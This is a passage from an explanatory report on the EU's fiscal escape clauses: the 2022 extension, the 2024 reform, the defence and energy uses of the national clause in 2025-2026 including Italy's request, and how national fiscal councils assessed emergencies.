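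Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank (2022), reached a similar view that month and saw "no convincing case" for the extension. It accepted that a different fiscal policy would be advisable if demand collapsed, but pointed out that this was not the main scenario of most forecasters, including the Commission. It estimated that only a few member states would have had to tighten their plans without it, while the extension made room for more borrowing.

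The Commission agreed with its critics that a broad stimulus in 2023 was unwarranted, that governments with high debts should limit the growth of current spending, and that energy aid should be temporary and targeted. Paschal Donohoe, the president of the Eurogroup, said the extension did not change the plan to move from supportive budgets in 2022 to neutral ones in 2023, and if he was right, few governments needed the extension.

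The remaining argument for keeping the clause in force was insurance. Nobody could know in May 2022 whether Russian gas would keep flowing, and governments would have to write their 2023 budgets before the winter. The forecast did get much worse. By November, the European Commission expected the EU economy to contract over the winter and to grow by only 0.3% in 2023 (*Annual Sustainable Growth Survey 2023*, 2022), though this was still far from the collapse of 2020.

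A better argument for the Commission's position rests on lost income, which its output test could not measure. When imported energy becomes more expensive, a country can produce as much as before and still be poorer, because more of what it earns goes abroad. In June 2023 the Fiscal Board estimated that the euro area had lost real income worth more than 2% of GDP this way in 2022, in a shock larger than the oil crises of the 1970s (European Commission's *The European Fiscal Board assesses the appropriate fiscal stance* (2023)). Households felt this as a downturn, whatever had happened to GDP. But borrowing cannot recover income that has gone to foreign energy suppliers. It can only spread the loss differently between people or over time, which is a reason to provide targeted help but a poor reason to relax every country's limits.

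The same insurance was available without extending the clause. Ministers could have let it lapse and activated it again if the economy had collapsed. In March 2020 they had agreed to activate it three days after the Commission proposed doing so. The unusual event provision covered countries with particular burdens. The German Council of Economic Experts (2021), which advises the German government, noted that the normal rules also left the Commission plenty of flexibility, and that a breach of the debt-reduction benchmark had never led to an excessive deficit procedure.

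If the clause had lapsed, governments and lenders might have read this as a signal to cut spending just as energy bills were rising, and activating it again later could have alarmed markets. The Commission also wanted to move gradually from broad pandemic support to targeted measures, and the extension gave it a year to do so. Whether those benefits outweighed the damage to the test is a matter of judgement. The decision would have been easier to defend as a precaution under a new heading than as a response to a continuing downturn, which the Commission's own figures no longer showed.

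Thygesen called the Commission's use of the clause an "extensive interpretation". He said that some member states were unconvinced by the proposal but that the Council would probably accept it. He expected the damage to show in governments' behaviour, and doubted that they would comply any better with the more specific advice they were now receiving. In May 2022 the Commission wrote excessive-deficit reports on 18 member states but proposed no new procedures, citing exceptional uncertainty as it had two years before. It also judged that the debt benchmark would require too much too soon.

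### The end of the clause

EU output grew by 3.5% in 2022, according to the European Commission's *2023 annual report of the European Fiscal Board* (2023), more than the 2.7% the Commission had forecast in the month of the extension. In its fiscal guidance of March 2023, the Commission confirmed that the clause would end that December.

Growth forecasts alone do not explain why the Commission let the clause end after 2023. In May 2022 it had extended the clause through 2023, when it expected growth of 2.3%, yet in November 2022 it forecast only 1.6% for 2024, the first year without the clause. Other circumstances had changed more. Energy prices had come down by mid-2023, and the Fiscal Board judged that the EU and its governments had been successful overall in containing the crisis. It also helped that the Commission had already named the end of 2023, because only a further extension would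 have needed a new argument. In effect, this was almost an automatic expiry, although no law imposed it and the end of 2022 had once looked just as settled.

The requirements came back in stages. On 24 May 2023, while the clause was still in force, the Commission issued its recommendations for the 2024 budgets. Agence Europe's *European Commission recommends a prudent fiscal policy for 2024* reports that these were the Commission's first "quantified recommendations on fiscal policies" since March 2020. The European Commission (2023) recommended that countries that had reached their medium-term objective maintain a sound position in 2024, and it gave the other countries individual figures. Governments therefore knew their targets several months before the targets took effect.

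The rules that would follow the clause were still undecided. The Commission had proposed reforms, but the preventive arm could change only if the European Parliament and the Council agreed, and the Parliament was due to stop sitting in April 2024. The French Senate concluded in an opinion on the reform that 2024 would inevitably be a transitional year, with the pre-pandemic rules in force until the legislators replaced them.

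## The 2024 rewrite of the clause and its use in 2025 and 2026

The EU's legislators completed the reform on 29 April 2024, four months after the clause had lapsed. They gave the general escape clause its own article, which requires a formal decision and a time limit, and added a separate national escape clause for individual countries. The Council has not activated the new general clause, but it has activated the national clause for most member states, chiefly so that they can spend more on defence.

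### What the Fiscal Board had asked for

Drawing lessons from the pandemic, the European Fiscal Board's annual report of November 2021 criticised the political leeway in activating, extending and ending the clause. According to Agence Europe, the Board wanted the EU to activate the clause only in truly exceptional circumstances and to base activation and deactivation on independent economic analysis. It also asked the EU to specify which body activates, monitors and ends the clause, and how the normal rules return afterwards.

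The European Fiscal Board wanted to replace the Pact's various exceptions with a single escape clause. The clause would complete a simpler set of rules, with one long-run goal for debt and one main instrument, a limit on the growth of government spending. The VoxEU article on the report also argued that, if the old rules stayed, the Commission and individual governments should stop routinely negotiating exceptions between themselves and passing the results through the Council.

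The legislators adopted the spending limit. Each government now submits a plan to put its finances in order over four years, or up to seven if it commits to certain reforms and investments. The Council then sets a net expenditure path, which caps how much the government's spending can grow each year. The cap applies to spending minus new revenue, so a government that raises taxes can spend more. Under the new law, an escape clause lets a government exceed this path.

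### What the legislators adopted

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024) contains the general clause in Article 25 and the national clause in Article 26:

| | General clause (Article 25) | National clause (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Commission recommendation | request from the member state, then Commission recommendation |
| Decision | Council | Council |
| Trigger | severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU | exceptional circumstances outside the state's control, with a major impact on its public finances |
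| Sustainability condition | yes | yes |
| First period | one year | any period the Council specifies |
| Extensions | up to one year each, if the downturn persists | up to one year each, if the circumstances persist |
| European Fiscal Board | opinion on extensions | no role |

The Board got most of what it wanted on who decides. In 2020 the ministers only published a statement agreeing with the Commission. They now have to adopt a formal recommendation with a time limit, normally within four weeks.

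The time limit also means that disagreement among ministers can now end the clause. An activation under Article 25 ends after a year unless the Commission recommends an extension and enough ministers vote for it, whereas from 2020 to 2023 the clause stayed in force until somebody ended it. Pench attributes the stricter procedure to unease among member states, notably Germany, about how permissively the Commission had applied the clause during and after the pandemic.

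If Article 25 had applied in March 2020, the ministers would have needed three extensions to keep the clause in force until the end of 2023. The extension due in spring 2022 would have been the hardest to justify, because the article requires that the severe downturn "persists" and the Commission was by then forecasting growth. But the Commission was already claiming that the downturn was not over, which is the finding that Article 25 requires. The Board, which was unconvinced, would have had to give an opinion, though nothing in the article stops the Council from extending the clause against its advice. Having to endorse a doubtful claim might have deterred some ministers, but the outcome could easily have been the same.

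The legislators provided only partly for independent analysis. The Commission recommends activation on the basis of its own analysis, and the Board gives an opinion only on extensions. There is a case for this division, since speed mattered in March 2020 and nobody doubted the emergency, while the decision that drew the most criticism was the extension of 2022. But an opinion on whether a downturn persists depends on what the Council found when it activated the clause. If the Council relies on a few sentences of evidence, as it did in 2020, the Board has no agreed measure for judging a year later whether the emergency is over.

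Article 25, like the 2011 wording, does not define a severe downturn. It sets no minimum fall in output and does not specify whether a forecast is enough to activate the clause. Reserving the clause for truly exceptional circumstances, as the Board called for, therefore still depends on the restraint of the institutions that use it.

The rewrite also left the sustainability condition without a test. Article 25 requires the Commission to keep monitoring debt sustainability during the downturn, but does not require it to publish a finding for each country or to propose ending the clause if a country's debt becomes dangerous.

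Pench points out that the law does not specify what happens once a suspension's time limit has passed. A government might have to present a new plan, or revise the existing one and catch up on some of the adjustment it has missed. He suggests that the drafters assumed both the emergency and the measures would be temporary, so that a country's finances would return to their earlier position without further instructions. That assumption fits a flood or a short recession, when emergency spending stops and tax receipts recover, but fits poorly if a government has used the suspension to take on lasting commitments.

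The reform also kept a separate national clause, which, unlike the general one, has no one-year limit on its first period and no role for the Fiscal Board. Within a year of the reform, the Commission proposed using the national clause for nearly the whole EU at once.

### How the control account works

The Commission keeps a control account for each country to check whether it follows its spending path. Spending above the path counts as a debit and spending below it as a credit. The balance carries over from year to year, so small overruns add up. A government that exceeds its path by 0.4% of GDP in one year and stays 0.1% below it in the next has a debit of 0.3%. If the debit grows beyond a set margin and the country's debt is above 60% of GDP, the country should in principle face an excessive deficit procedure, even if its deficit is below 3%.

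Deviations under an escape clause do not count toward the account's balance, and the Commission tracks them separately as a memo item. Without this exemption, a government could spend money in an emergency with the Council's permission and then face a procedure for doing so, so the permission would be worth little. The exemption applies only to the account, and the government still has to pay interest on the money it borrowed.

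Pench and the Commission disagree about how much the exemption covers. Pench reads the provision as unconditional, so deviations do not count while a clause applies, whatever their size. The Commission reads it as covering only deviations that the Council has allowed, and this reading has prevailed in practice. The *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026), a survey of national fiscal councils by the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions, describes an "augmented" control account for countries using the national clause. The account registers overspending only if it exceeds the permitted amount.

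### The national clause for defence

In March 2025, with Russia's war against Ukraine in its fourth year, the European Commission wanted governments to spend much more on defence. It could not use the general clause because there was no severe downturn. Instead, in *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025), it invited every member state to request the national clause and called this a coordinated activation.

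The Commission argued that the war and the threat to European security were exceptional circumstances outside any member state's control. It counted the defence spending that governments had already undertaken or were planning as the required "major impact" on public finances. This stretches the idea of an impact, because governments decide to raise defence budgets, even if they believe they have no responsible alternative, whereas tax receipts fall in a recession whatever a government does. On the Commission's reasoning, a government can partly satisfy the condition by planning to spend the money.

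The permission had several limits:

- It covered only the increase in defence spending since 2021, the last year before the full-scale invasion, but included both equipment and running costs such as soldiers' pay.
- It was worth at most 1.5% of GDP in any one year.
- It would run for four years, from 2025 to 2028. Equipment that arrived later would still count if the government had signed the contract in time.

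Suppose a country's defence spending has risen from 1.5% of GDP in 2021 to 2.5%, and total spending is 1.3% of GDP above its path. The increase in defence spending accounts for 1 point of the excess, and the Commission records the remaining 0.3 points in the control account as usual. If defence spending had risen by 2 points, the clause would have covered only 1.5 points.

The cap lets some countries exceed their actual spending paths by more than 1.5% of GDP. The 2024 reform includes two safeguards that can make a country's path stricter than its debt outlook alone would require. Under one of them, countries with debt above 90% of GDP must reduce it by an average of at least 1 percentage point a year. The Commission measures the 1.5% from the path without these safeguards. If the safeguards had lowered a country's permitted spending by 0.3% of GDP, the country could in effect exceed its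 actual path by 1.8%. The Commission said this would apply the sustainability condition equally to all member states.

By June 2025, 16 countries had applied to use the clause. The Commission recommended activation for 15 of them, including Belgium, Greece, Poland and the Baltic states, according to *Commissione Ue*, an Italian news report. Germany had to wait because it had not yet submitted its medium-term plan. A year later, 17 countries were using the clause, including Germany and Austria.

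Some countries that joined had less to gain than some that stayed out. Pench argues that low-debt countries hardly needed the clause, since the new rules rarely constrain them as long as their deficits stay below 3% of GDP. The clause was worth more to highly indebted countries, but in Bruegel's *European Union fiscal rules* (2025), he noted that France, Italy and Spain had so far declined to use it, presumably because they feared how lenders would react to more borrowing, even if the EU allowed it.

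Pench also thought the clause could help these countries qualify for ECB support. The ECB has a programme for buying a country's bonds if its borrowing costs jump without good reason, but the country must comply with the EU's fiscal rules to qualify. A government that overspends under an escape clause can still count as compliant. The clause might therefore help a highly indebted country more in a market panic than in its yearly budget.

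### Does the 1.5% cap bind?

The Commission called the cap "necessary to ensure that fiscal sustainability is not endangered", but did not explain how it arrived at 1.5%. Commission President von der Leyen had mentioned the figure in a speech in Munich in February 2025, a month before the communication appeared.

Pench doubts that the cap has a legal basis, because Article 26 does not limit the size of a deviation. He thinks the article does implicitly limit its purpose, since the extra spending must respond to the emergency, so a government could not use the defence clause to pay for pensions. He also rejects the sustainability argument, because borrowing an additional 1.5% of GDP a year is much more dangerous for a government with debt at 130% of GDP and rising interest costs than for one with debt at 30%. He expected the Commission to announce the cap firmly and then be reluctant, or even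 unable, to enforce it.

The Commission has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. It promised to check the legal conditions for each country that applied, so the cap supplemented that assessment. A common figure is also easy to verify, and governments could not bargain over it one by one. Even an arbitrary ceiling was an improvement on 2020, when ministers set no limit on how far governments could depart from the rules.

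Experience so far supports neither side completely. The Commission has kept counting deviations beyond the permitted amount. But by June 2026 Estonia and Latvia had used the full 1.5%, and the Commission was offering to let them exceed it for energy investment after an additional sustainability assessment. The Commission made this offer openly and for a small amount, rather than quietly ignoring a breach. Still, it was now willing to negotiate a limit that had been necessary for sustainability a year earlier.

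### An emergency that is not temporary

Pench's other objection is that the drafters of the national clause had in mind a temporary shock from outside, such as a natural disaster. The threat from Russia had been growing for years, and nobody expected it to disappear by 2028. He thinks an initial period of four years was probably longer than the drafters intended.

Unlike Article 25, Article 26 of the European Union's regulation lets the Council choose any length for the first period, though each extension can last at most a year. By starting with four years, the Commission avoided the yearly decisions that legislators had introduced after the pandemic. A one-year activation with three extensions would have covered the same period, but the Council would have had to confirm before each extension that the circumstances persisted.

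The European Commission wrote of a "transition to a structurally higher level" of defence spending and expected governments to pay for that level after 2028 by gradually cutting or limiting other spending. On this view, the clause gives governments time to adjust their budgets but does not cover the permanent cost. The argument is coherent, because a government that has to find 1% of GDP for its army at short notice will do less damage if it can spread the cuts and tax increases over several years. But it depends on governments beginning to adjust, which Article 26 does not require.

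The Fiscal Board accepted the defence activation on similar terms. The European Fiscal Board (2025) advised governments using the clause to present robust plans for financing higher defence spending, with matching adjustments elsewhere, and wanted the flexibility "strictly confined to defence spending". According to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area*, the Board's chairman, Pieter Hasekamp, saw a risk to the sustainability of public finances and estimated that the stimulus would reach 0.5% of euro-area GDP in 2026 if every euro-area country used the clause. George Kopits, another member, urged governments to start planning reforms or higher taxes at once. The Board had no formal part in the decision and gave these views in its regular report on the euro area's budgets.

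Germany dealt with the same problem by amending its constitution in March 2025 so that defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards its borrowing limit, with no end date. Germany was more candid about how long the need would last, but it also removed any date on which somebody would have to justify the exemption. Pench preferred the temporary clause overall, even though he thought the Commission was stretching it. He argued that if the extra defence spending is permanent, taxes or cuts elsewhere should eventually pay for it, and that a temporary exemption at least keeps that obligation in place.

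### The energy shock of 2026

In February 2026 a war in the Middle East set off another sharp rise in energy prices, the first energy shock since the reform. The Commission declined in March to activate the general clause because it saw no severe economic downturn, treating that legal condition as a real limit.

The refusal contrasts with May 2022, when the Commission cited high energy prices and uncertainty to keep the clause in force although it expected the economy to grow. The difference has several possible explanations: prolonging a suspension takes less political effort than starting one, the new law requires a formal decision, and the budgetary response was much smaller. By June 2026 governments had adopted emergency support worth 0.1% of the EU's GDP, compared with an IMF figure of 2.2% for 2022, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*.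 One case is not enough to tell how much of the Commission's restraint came from the new law.

Pressure then moved to the national clause, as Italy campaigned for permission to cushion the effects of higher energy prices. On 3 June the Commission offered a compromise that would let countries already using the clause for defence ask to use part of it for energy. *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis at the press conference* gives the limits as 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total between 2026 and 2028, so a government can use the full yearly amount in only two of the three years. For most countries the energy spending comes out of the existing 1.5%.

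The Commission allowed only some kinds of energy spending. Euronews (2026) lists electricity grids, renewable energy, storage, connections between national networks and the electrification of industry. Such projects reduce the need for imported fuel, whereas a general subsidy for petrol or heating would increase demand for it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Commission described the extension as "temporary and limited" and justified it by Europe's need to invest in its long-term energy security.

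### The Fiscal Board's objection

A week later the Board publicly opposed the proposal. According to the European Commission's summary of the Board's report, the Board feared that governments would use the new flexibility well beyond what was strictly necessary. It recalled the energy crisis of 2022-23, when broad support continued long after prices had returned to normal. It also objected in principle that if the EU grants an exemption whenever there is political pressure to spend more on something, governments will come to think they never have to choose between priorities.

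Hasekamp explained why the Board had accepted the exemption for defence but not the one for energy. He said there had been a clear emergency in 2025, whereas the geopolitical case for energy was less obvious. The proposal implied that the EU could reinterpret its rules in every new crisis, which would weaken their credibility. The timing was also poor, because inflation was rising, the euro area's deficit was on course for 3.5% of GDP in 2027, and most governments had not fully reversed their pandemic budget expansion. The Board calculated that governments' own plans implied fiscal tightening of 0.5% of GDP in 2027, but it expected a loosening of 0.2%. The defence clause explained only a small part of the difference.

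The Board and the Commission were closer on energy policy than this suggests. "The energy shock is real, but it calls for transformation, not stimulus," Hasekamp said, and most of the measures on the Commission's list count as transformation. They disagreed mainly about funding. The Board wanted governments to offset any energy support with spending cuts or new revenue, while the Commission was willing to let them borrow.

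The Commission's best argument is that the amounts are small and that a country that builds grids and storage now will suffer less from the next shock. But that would have been true before the war and will still be true after it, so it is an argument for treating energy investment more favourably in the ordinary rules. Article 26 requires exceptional circumstances with a major impact on public finances, and emergency support worth 0.1% of GDP is weak evidence of such an impact. The Board's position was therefore closer to the purpose of the clause, though its fear that the exemption would spread widely remains a prediction.

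### Italy's application

Italy had long avoided the national clause. In October 2025 its finance ministry postponed the decision on whether to use it until it had seen how much cheap EU defence loans would cover, according to Defense News' *Italy lines up fallback plan for freeing €12 billion defense spending* (2025). The government had also said it did not want to use the clause while Italy's deficit was above 3% of GDP. Italy was in an excessive deficit procedure and expected to cut its deficit to 2.8% in 2026.

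Italy's deficit for 2025 was 3.1%. Because the Commission had attached energy to the defence clause, Italy had to activate the clause for defence to spend more on energy. Agence Europe's *European Commission to grant greater fiscal flexibility to certain EU countries* noted that this would complicate Italy's exit from the excessive deficit procedure. In July Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's coalition broadly agreed to use the clause to help families and businesses with energy bills in 2027 and 2028. Reuters' *Italy to use EU budget leeway to fund energy-relief measures in 2027-2028* (2026) described this as a sign that Italy was preparing to give up trying to leave the procedure, a year before a general election.

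Italy applied to use the clause on 11 September, according to UA.News' *EC backs Italy’s defence and energy escape clause*, which relays a report by the Italian agency ANSA. The Commission assessed the request favourably, and a spokesperson said that activation would not threaten Italy's medium-term fiscal sustainability. The Council approved it on 9 November 2026, according to TASR's *EÚ schválila Taliansku doložku pre investície do obrany a energetiky*. The Network had counted 18 member states using the clause in the summer, so Italy's approval brings the total to 19 of the 27. France is not among them.

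In its request, Italy cited Russia's war and the conflict in the Persian Gulf, which it said threatened Europe's long-term energy security. Finance minister Giancarlo Giorgetti argued that the clause would strengthen the country's defence and energy supply while keeping its public finances sustainable. Il Tempo's *Ok Ue all’Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia* quotes him proudly calling the inclusion of energy an Italian battle that would benefit every European country wishing to use it. He also mentioned detailed discussions with the Commission about which measures would qualify. This is close to the bilateral bargaining that the 2021 VoxEU article proposed to end, although here the result applied to other countries too.

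The Council's terms are much more specific than anything the ministers agreed in 2020. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* reports that Italy's energy measures must be targeted, cost-effective, paid for from national funds and decided on after 28 February 2026. The increase in defence spending counts from 2024, not from 2021. Italy has to report to the Commission every April and October, and the Commission decides which measures qualify. Italy's initial list includes solar panels, energy storage and more efficient buildings, but also railways, public transport and biofuels. Some of these are only loosely connected to a war in the Gulf, so much will depend on how strictly the Commission checks the list.

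Italy plans to use only part of what it has been offered. In its request, it projected that defence spending would rise by up to 0.9 percentage points of GDP by the end of 2028. But its 2027 budget provides for at most 0.3% of GDP for defence and 0.3% for energy in each of the next two years, well below the 1.5% cap.

The Council's recommendation also addresses what happens after the clause expires, which Article 26 leaves open. The Commission estimated that if Italy used the full 1.5%, its deficit in 2028 would be 1.1 points of GDP higher than on its original path, and its debt 1.3 points higher. Italy would need an additional budget adjustment after the clause expires, and it has promised to make one in its next plan. This is more than any government had to promise in 2020. But Italy's election is due in 2027, so a different government may have to keep the promise.

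### What happens after 2028

For most countries the clause expires at the end of 2028. Defence spending excluded from the control account will then count again, apart from late deliveries under existing contracts. If a government is still spending 1% of GDP more on defence and has not offset the increase elsewhere, its spending will suddenly be far above its path.

Eight of the national councils surveyed by the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions, including those of Germany, Poland and Finland, described this as a very important risk to fiscal sustainability. The Network cites a Fiscal Board estimate that many countries would need to adjust by more than 1% of GDP, "well beyond" what is usually considered feasible. The European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, has also warned of a fiscal "cliff" in 2028, according to Paperjam (2026). In *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis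 at the Eurogroup press conference*, Dombrovskis agreed with the IMF that governments should already be planning for after the clause ends.

The Council can postpone the problem by extending the clause for a year at a time, as long as the exceptional circumstances persist. If Russia still threatens its neighbours in 2028, that condition will be easy to meet. Governments that have put off the adjustment will have the strongest reason to ask for more time, and Article 26 does not require the Council to consult the Fiscal Board before granting it.

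## What fiscal councils and courts said about whether an emergency existed

Most member states also have budget rules in national law, usually with escape clauses. Fiscal councils have had a formal role in these since 2012. In 2020 the French, Spanish and Irish councils agreed that the pandemic was an emergency. Councils became more critical later, when governments kept the rules suspended after output had recovered and raised spending that had little to do with the crisis.

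### The Fiscal Compact and the 2012 principles

Many of the national rules come from the Fiscal Compact. Its signatories promised to write a limit on the structural deficit into national law, preferably into the constitution, with a correction mechanism that starts automatically if the budget deviates too far from its target. A government may temporarily depart from the limit in exceptional circumstances, meaning an unusual event or a severe economic downturn. The Compact takes these two grounds from the Pact.

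The same words therefore apply at both levels, but for the national rules a government or parliament usually decides whether they fit the facts.

The signatories left the details to the European Commission, which set out seven principles in *Common principles on national fiscal correction mechanisms* (2012). An escape clause may suspend the correction mechanism only temporarily, which the Commission explained as meaning for a defined period. When the suspension ends, the government must adopt a corrective plan that binds its next budgets, and it must reduce its structural deficit at least as fast as the Pact requires.

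The Commission also wanted an independent body to assess publicly whether the circumstances exist for "triggering, extending and exiting escape clauses". The government would then have to follow the assessment or explain why it had not. The Commission argued that this would stop governments from ignoring the assessments while leaving the decisions to them.

The EU's own general clause, then a year old, had none of these safeguards. On paper, the 2012 national design is more complete than even the 2024 rewrite of the EU clause.

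The German think tank cep approved of the principles in *Fiscal Correction Mechanism (Communication)* (2014) but found it unclear how far they bound governments. In 2013, legislators put part of the design into an EU regulation for the euro area. According to the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2011)821* (2013), fiscal councils must, "where appropriate", publicly assess any "occurrence or cessation" of the circumstances that allow a departure from the rules.

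A council can therefore announce both the start and the end of an emergency. The provision also repeats the sustainability condition, so a national council had grounds to examine the question that the Commission and the ministers did not address in March 2020. But the words "where appropriate" allow a council to stay silent.

### What the 2024 reform kept

The 2024 reform strengthened the councils in general but left their role in escape clauses unclear. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive amending Directive 2011/85/EU on requirements for budgetary frameworks* (2024) requires every member state to have an independent fiscal institution with adequate resources and access to information. A government that doesn't follow one of the institution's assessments must publicly explain why within two months. Grevesmühl's Commission discussion paper, *Independent Fiscal Institutions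 in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*, describes this as a stronger role for the councils in EU law.

The duty to comply or explain now covers a list of tasks, including economic forecasts, monitoring of national budget rules and certain assessments under the new EU regulations. Escape clauses are not on the list. A council could argue that monitoring includes them, because it cannot tell whether a government has broken a rule without knowing whether the rule was validly suspended. A finance ministry could reply that declaring an emergency is parliament's job and that the council should only check the figures.

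In the directive's preamble, the Council of the European Union wrote that the reform was "maintaining the advisory role" of fiscal councils and drew on the 2012 principles. This supports the broader reading, but a preamble doesn't impose a duty. The directive does require national escape clauses to name a limited number of specific circumstances.

Euro-area councils could still rely on the 2013 regulation, which the directive left in place, but the member states want to delete its paragraph on assessing exceptional circumstances as part of a wider simplification of the rules. Their negotiating position of December 2025 was published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The marked-up text suggests that the Commission had proposed deleting the whole article on independent monitoring. The member states would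 keep the duty to have a body that monitors national budget rules.

By June 2026 negotiators had produced a final compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) No 1173/2011 and (EU) No 473/2013* (2026), for the member states' ambassadors to consider. If the deletion becomes law, euro-area councils will lose their clearest mandate in EU legislation to say whether an emergency has begun or ended, and will have to rely on the 2012 principles and their national laws.

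The 2024 reform offers a weaker substitute. Under Article 23 of the EU regulation, a government may ask its fiscal council to assess whether it has kept to its net expenditure path and, if not, to analyse why. But the government does not have to ask, and it has little reason to if its case for leaving the path is doubtful.

### Who decides in each country

In about a third of member states, activating the EU clause also suspends the domestic rules, according to the European Fiscal Board's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Portugal's clause works this way. Linking the clauses is quick, and it prevents domestic rules from still binding a government after the EU has relaxed its own limits. But when the Commission and the ministers extend the EU clause, they also extend the national suspension, whatever the state of the country's own economy.

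In France, the High Council of Public Finances gives the government a non-binding opinion on whether exceptional circumstances exist. The council is attached to the national audit court, and six authorities appoint its members, so no single authority can easily fill it with allies.

Under Italy's constitution, an absolute majority of each chamber of parliament must authorise extra borrowing for an exceptional event, and the government must present a plan for returning to its target. The Parliamentary Budget Office, Italy's fiscal council, can comment but has no vote. Both chambers approved the first pandemic borrowing on 11 March 2020, nine days before the Commission proposed activating the EU clause. In Spain, the fiscal council, AIReF, reports on whether the circumstances are exceptional, and an absolute majority of the lower house must agree that they are.

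Finland comes closest to the 2012 principles. Its council gives an opinion on the start, extension and end of an escape from the structural balance rule, and the government must explain publicly if it disagrees with the council. But the council is a unit of about nine people inside the National Audit Office, who spend about half their working time on council work.

These differences had little effect between 2020 and 2023. The European Fiscal Board found that even countries with separate procedures typically activated and extended their clauses broadly in step with the EU. The pandemic explains this well in 2020 but less well for the later extensions, because economies recovered at different speeds.

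### The opinions of 2020

The French council had to give its opinion at almost the same time as the EU institutions were deciding. In mid-March the government submitted an emergency budget that assumed GDP would fall by 1% in 2020, close to the Commission's estimate of a few days earlier. The council agreed that the circumstances were exceptional, but warned that the forecast depended on a short lockdown and a rapid return of demand. Its agreement changed nothing, since the government was going to act anyway, but its warning was useful and soon proved right. French GDP fell by more than 7% that year.

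AIReF had better evidence because the Spanish government applied later, asking in October 2020 to suspend the national budget rules for 2020 and 2021. By then official statistics showed that output had fallen by more than a sixth in the second quarter. AIReF confirmed that the circumstances were exceptional, and the lower house approved the suspension that month. AIReF also pressed the government to publish a medium-term plan for reducing debt, much as the European Fiscal Board was asking the EU to say how the clause would end.

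The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council assesses whether the government complies with Ireland's domestic budget rule, which includes judging whether exceptional circumstances exist. In spring 2020 it found that they did.

Neither of Sweden's two main budget rules, a target for the budget surplus and ceilings on expenditure, has an escape clause. During the pandemic, the government missed the target and raised the ceilings. The European Fiscal Board reports that the Swedish Fiscal Policy Council found that the crisis justified these departures, but criticised the government for not presenting the plan that national law requires for returning to the target.

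### What councils did while the rules were suspended

Suspending the rules took away much of the councils' ordinary work, since there is little point in checking a budget against a rule that doesn't apply. The European Fiscal Board asked 26 councils in early 2023 what they had done instead. Thirteen had published on schedule but used their reports to discuss current budget issues and the consequences of the suspension. Eight had kept calculating whether the budget would have met the suspended rules. Three had kept monitoring at least one rule that still applied, and only two had stopped monitoring altogether.

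The eight councils that kept calculating did something valuable. When a council keeps publishing the gap between the budget and the suspended limit, parliament and lenders can see how far the government has gone past the limit and how much it will have to correct. Otherwise the gap may become clear only when the rule returns. The European Commission, by contrast, dropped its own numerical targets for most countries in 2020.

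Neither Spain nor Slovakia suspended all its fiscal rules during the emergency. Their fiscal councils continued to monitor expenditure ceilings in Spain and a separate limit on debt in Slovakia.

### More doubts about extensions

By the end of 2021 it was no longer obvious that the emergency was continuing. The EU IFIs' *European Fiscal Monitor* (2022), an earlier edition of the Network's survey, reports from 29 councils' accounts as of that December that economies had grown by about 5% on average that year. Governments' crisis measures had cost about 5% of GDP in 2020 and 4% in 2021, but those in their 2022 budgets were worth only about 1%.

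Most countries with a national clause had nevertheless prolonged it after the EU extended its own. The EU IFIs report that in countries where output had already returned to its pre-pandemic level, councils worried that governments would commit to too much long-term spending if they stayed outside the rules "without a compelling rationale". These councils were not asking for emergency aid to stop at once.

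Budget figures for the following year partly support this concern. The EU's combined deficit fell by more than 1 percentage point, to 3.4% of GDP in 2022, but the European Fiscal Board attributed much of the improvement to the end of pandemic support and to inflation, which raised tax receipts more than expected. In countries with debt above 60% of GDP, spending net of new revenue measures grew considerably faster than the economy's capacity, even excluding pandemic and energy support.

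This shows that a falling deficit was poor evidence that governments were keeping to emergency measures. It doesn't prove that the suspension caused the extra spending, because governments had often broken the rules when they were in force, and inflation would have pushed up some costs anyway.

Ireland's council made a related complaint at the end of 2023. It accused the government of presenting ordinary, lasting expenditure as temporary "non-core" spending, a category that had grown during the pandemic and the energy crisis. The Irish economy was growing so strongly by then that the council saw a risk of overheating. Nobody still disputed that there had been an emergency in 2020, but the council and the government disagreed about what counted as emergency spending.

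The Slovenian Fiscal Council made the most direct criticism of how the EU clause was used. In 2022, just after the Commission proposed extending the clause through 2023, the council gave a non-binding opinion on whether exceptional circumstances would exist that year. According to the European Fiscal Board, the council called the Commission's approach to the escape clauses "largely discretionary" and said it left national councils little or no freedom to decide whether their own clauses should end.

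If the council had found that the emergency was over, it would have had to tell its government that the Commission was misapplying its own rules. Finance ministries could then have cited the Commission's position against the council.

Portugal's and Finland's councils warned that national law was unclear about how to deactivate the clause and how to return to the limits afterwards. These provisions were being used for the first time, and the councils could see that legislators had given more thought to suspending the rules than to restoring them.

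The known objections therefore concern extensions, exits and unrelated spending far more than activation. One reason is that activation was easy to justify in 2020. Another is that spending freely remains politically appealing even as output recovers and the economic case for a suspension weakens.

### Comply or explain in practice

In the European Fiscal Board's survey, most councils reported that governments gave them explanations on time, usually within two months, but only 13% described the explanations as comprehensive. Councils more often found them selective or uneven, or of little value. An earlier study of the first years of the Fiscal Compact had similar findings, and the Board saw no meaningful progress since.

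At the time of the survey, the Compact's version of the duty applied in 22 member states and covered only a few decisions, including those on escape clauses. Spain and the Netherlands had broader legal duties, while Ireland and Austria relied on a public commitment by the government.

In 2016 Slovakia's Council for Budget Responsibility concluded that the government had broken the national structural balance rule in 2015, and proposed starting the correction mechanism. The government refused, citing, among other reasons, the EU institutions' finding that Slovakia was broadly compliant with the Pact. This satisfied its duty to explain, and shows how a lenient EU judgement can help a government reject a stricter national one. The government agreed when the council tried again in 2019.

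If a council announces a breach and the Commission later finds none, the council has to defend itself, even if its economic analysis was better. The European Fiscal Board believes this risk makes some councils cautious. Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office, for example, repeatedly stressed that its conclusions depended on exemptions the Commission had yet to decide on. Still, more than a third of councils told the Network that they had reached a materially different conclusion from the Commission at least once.

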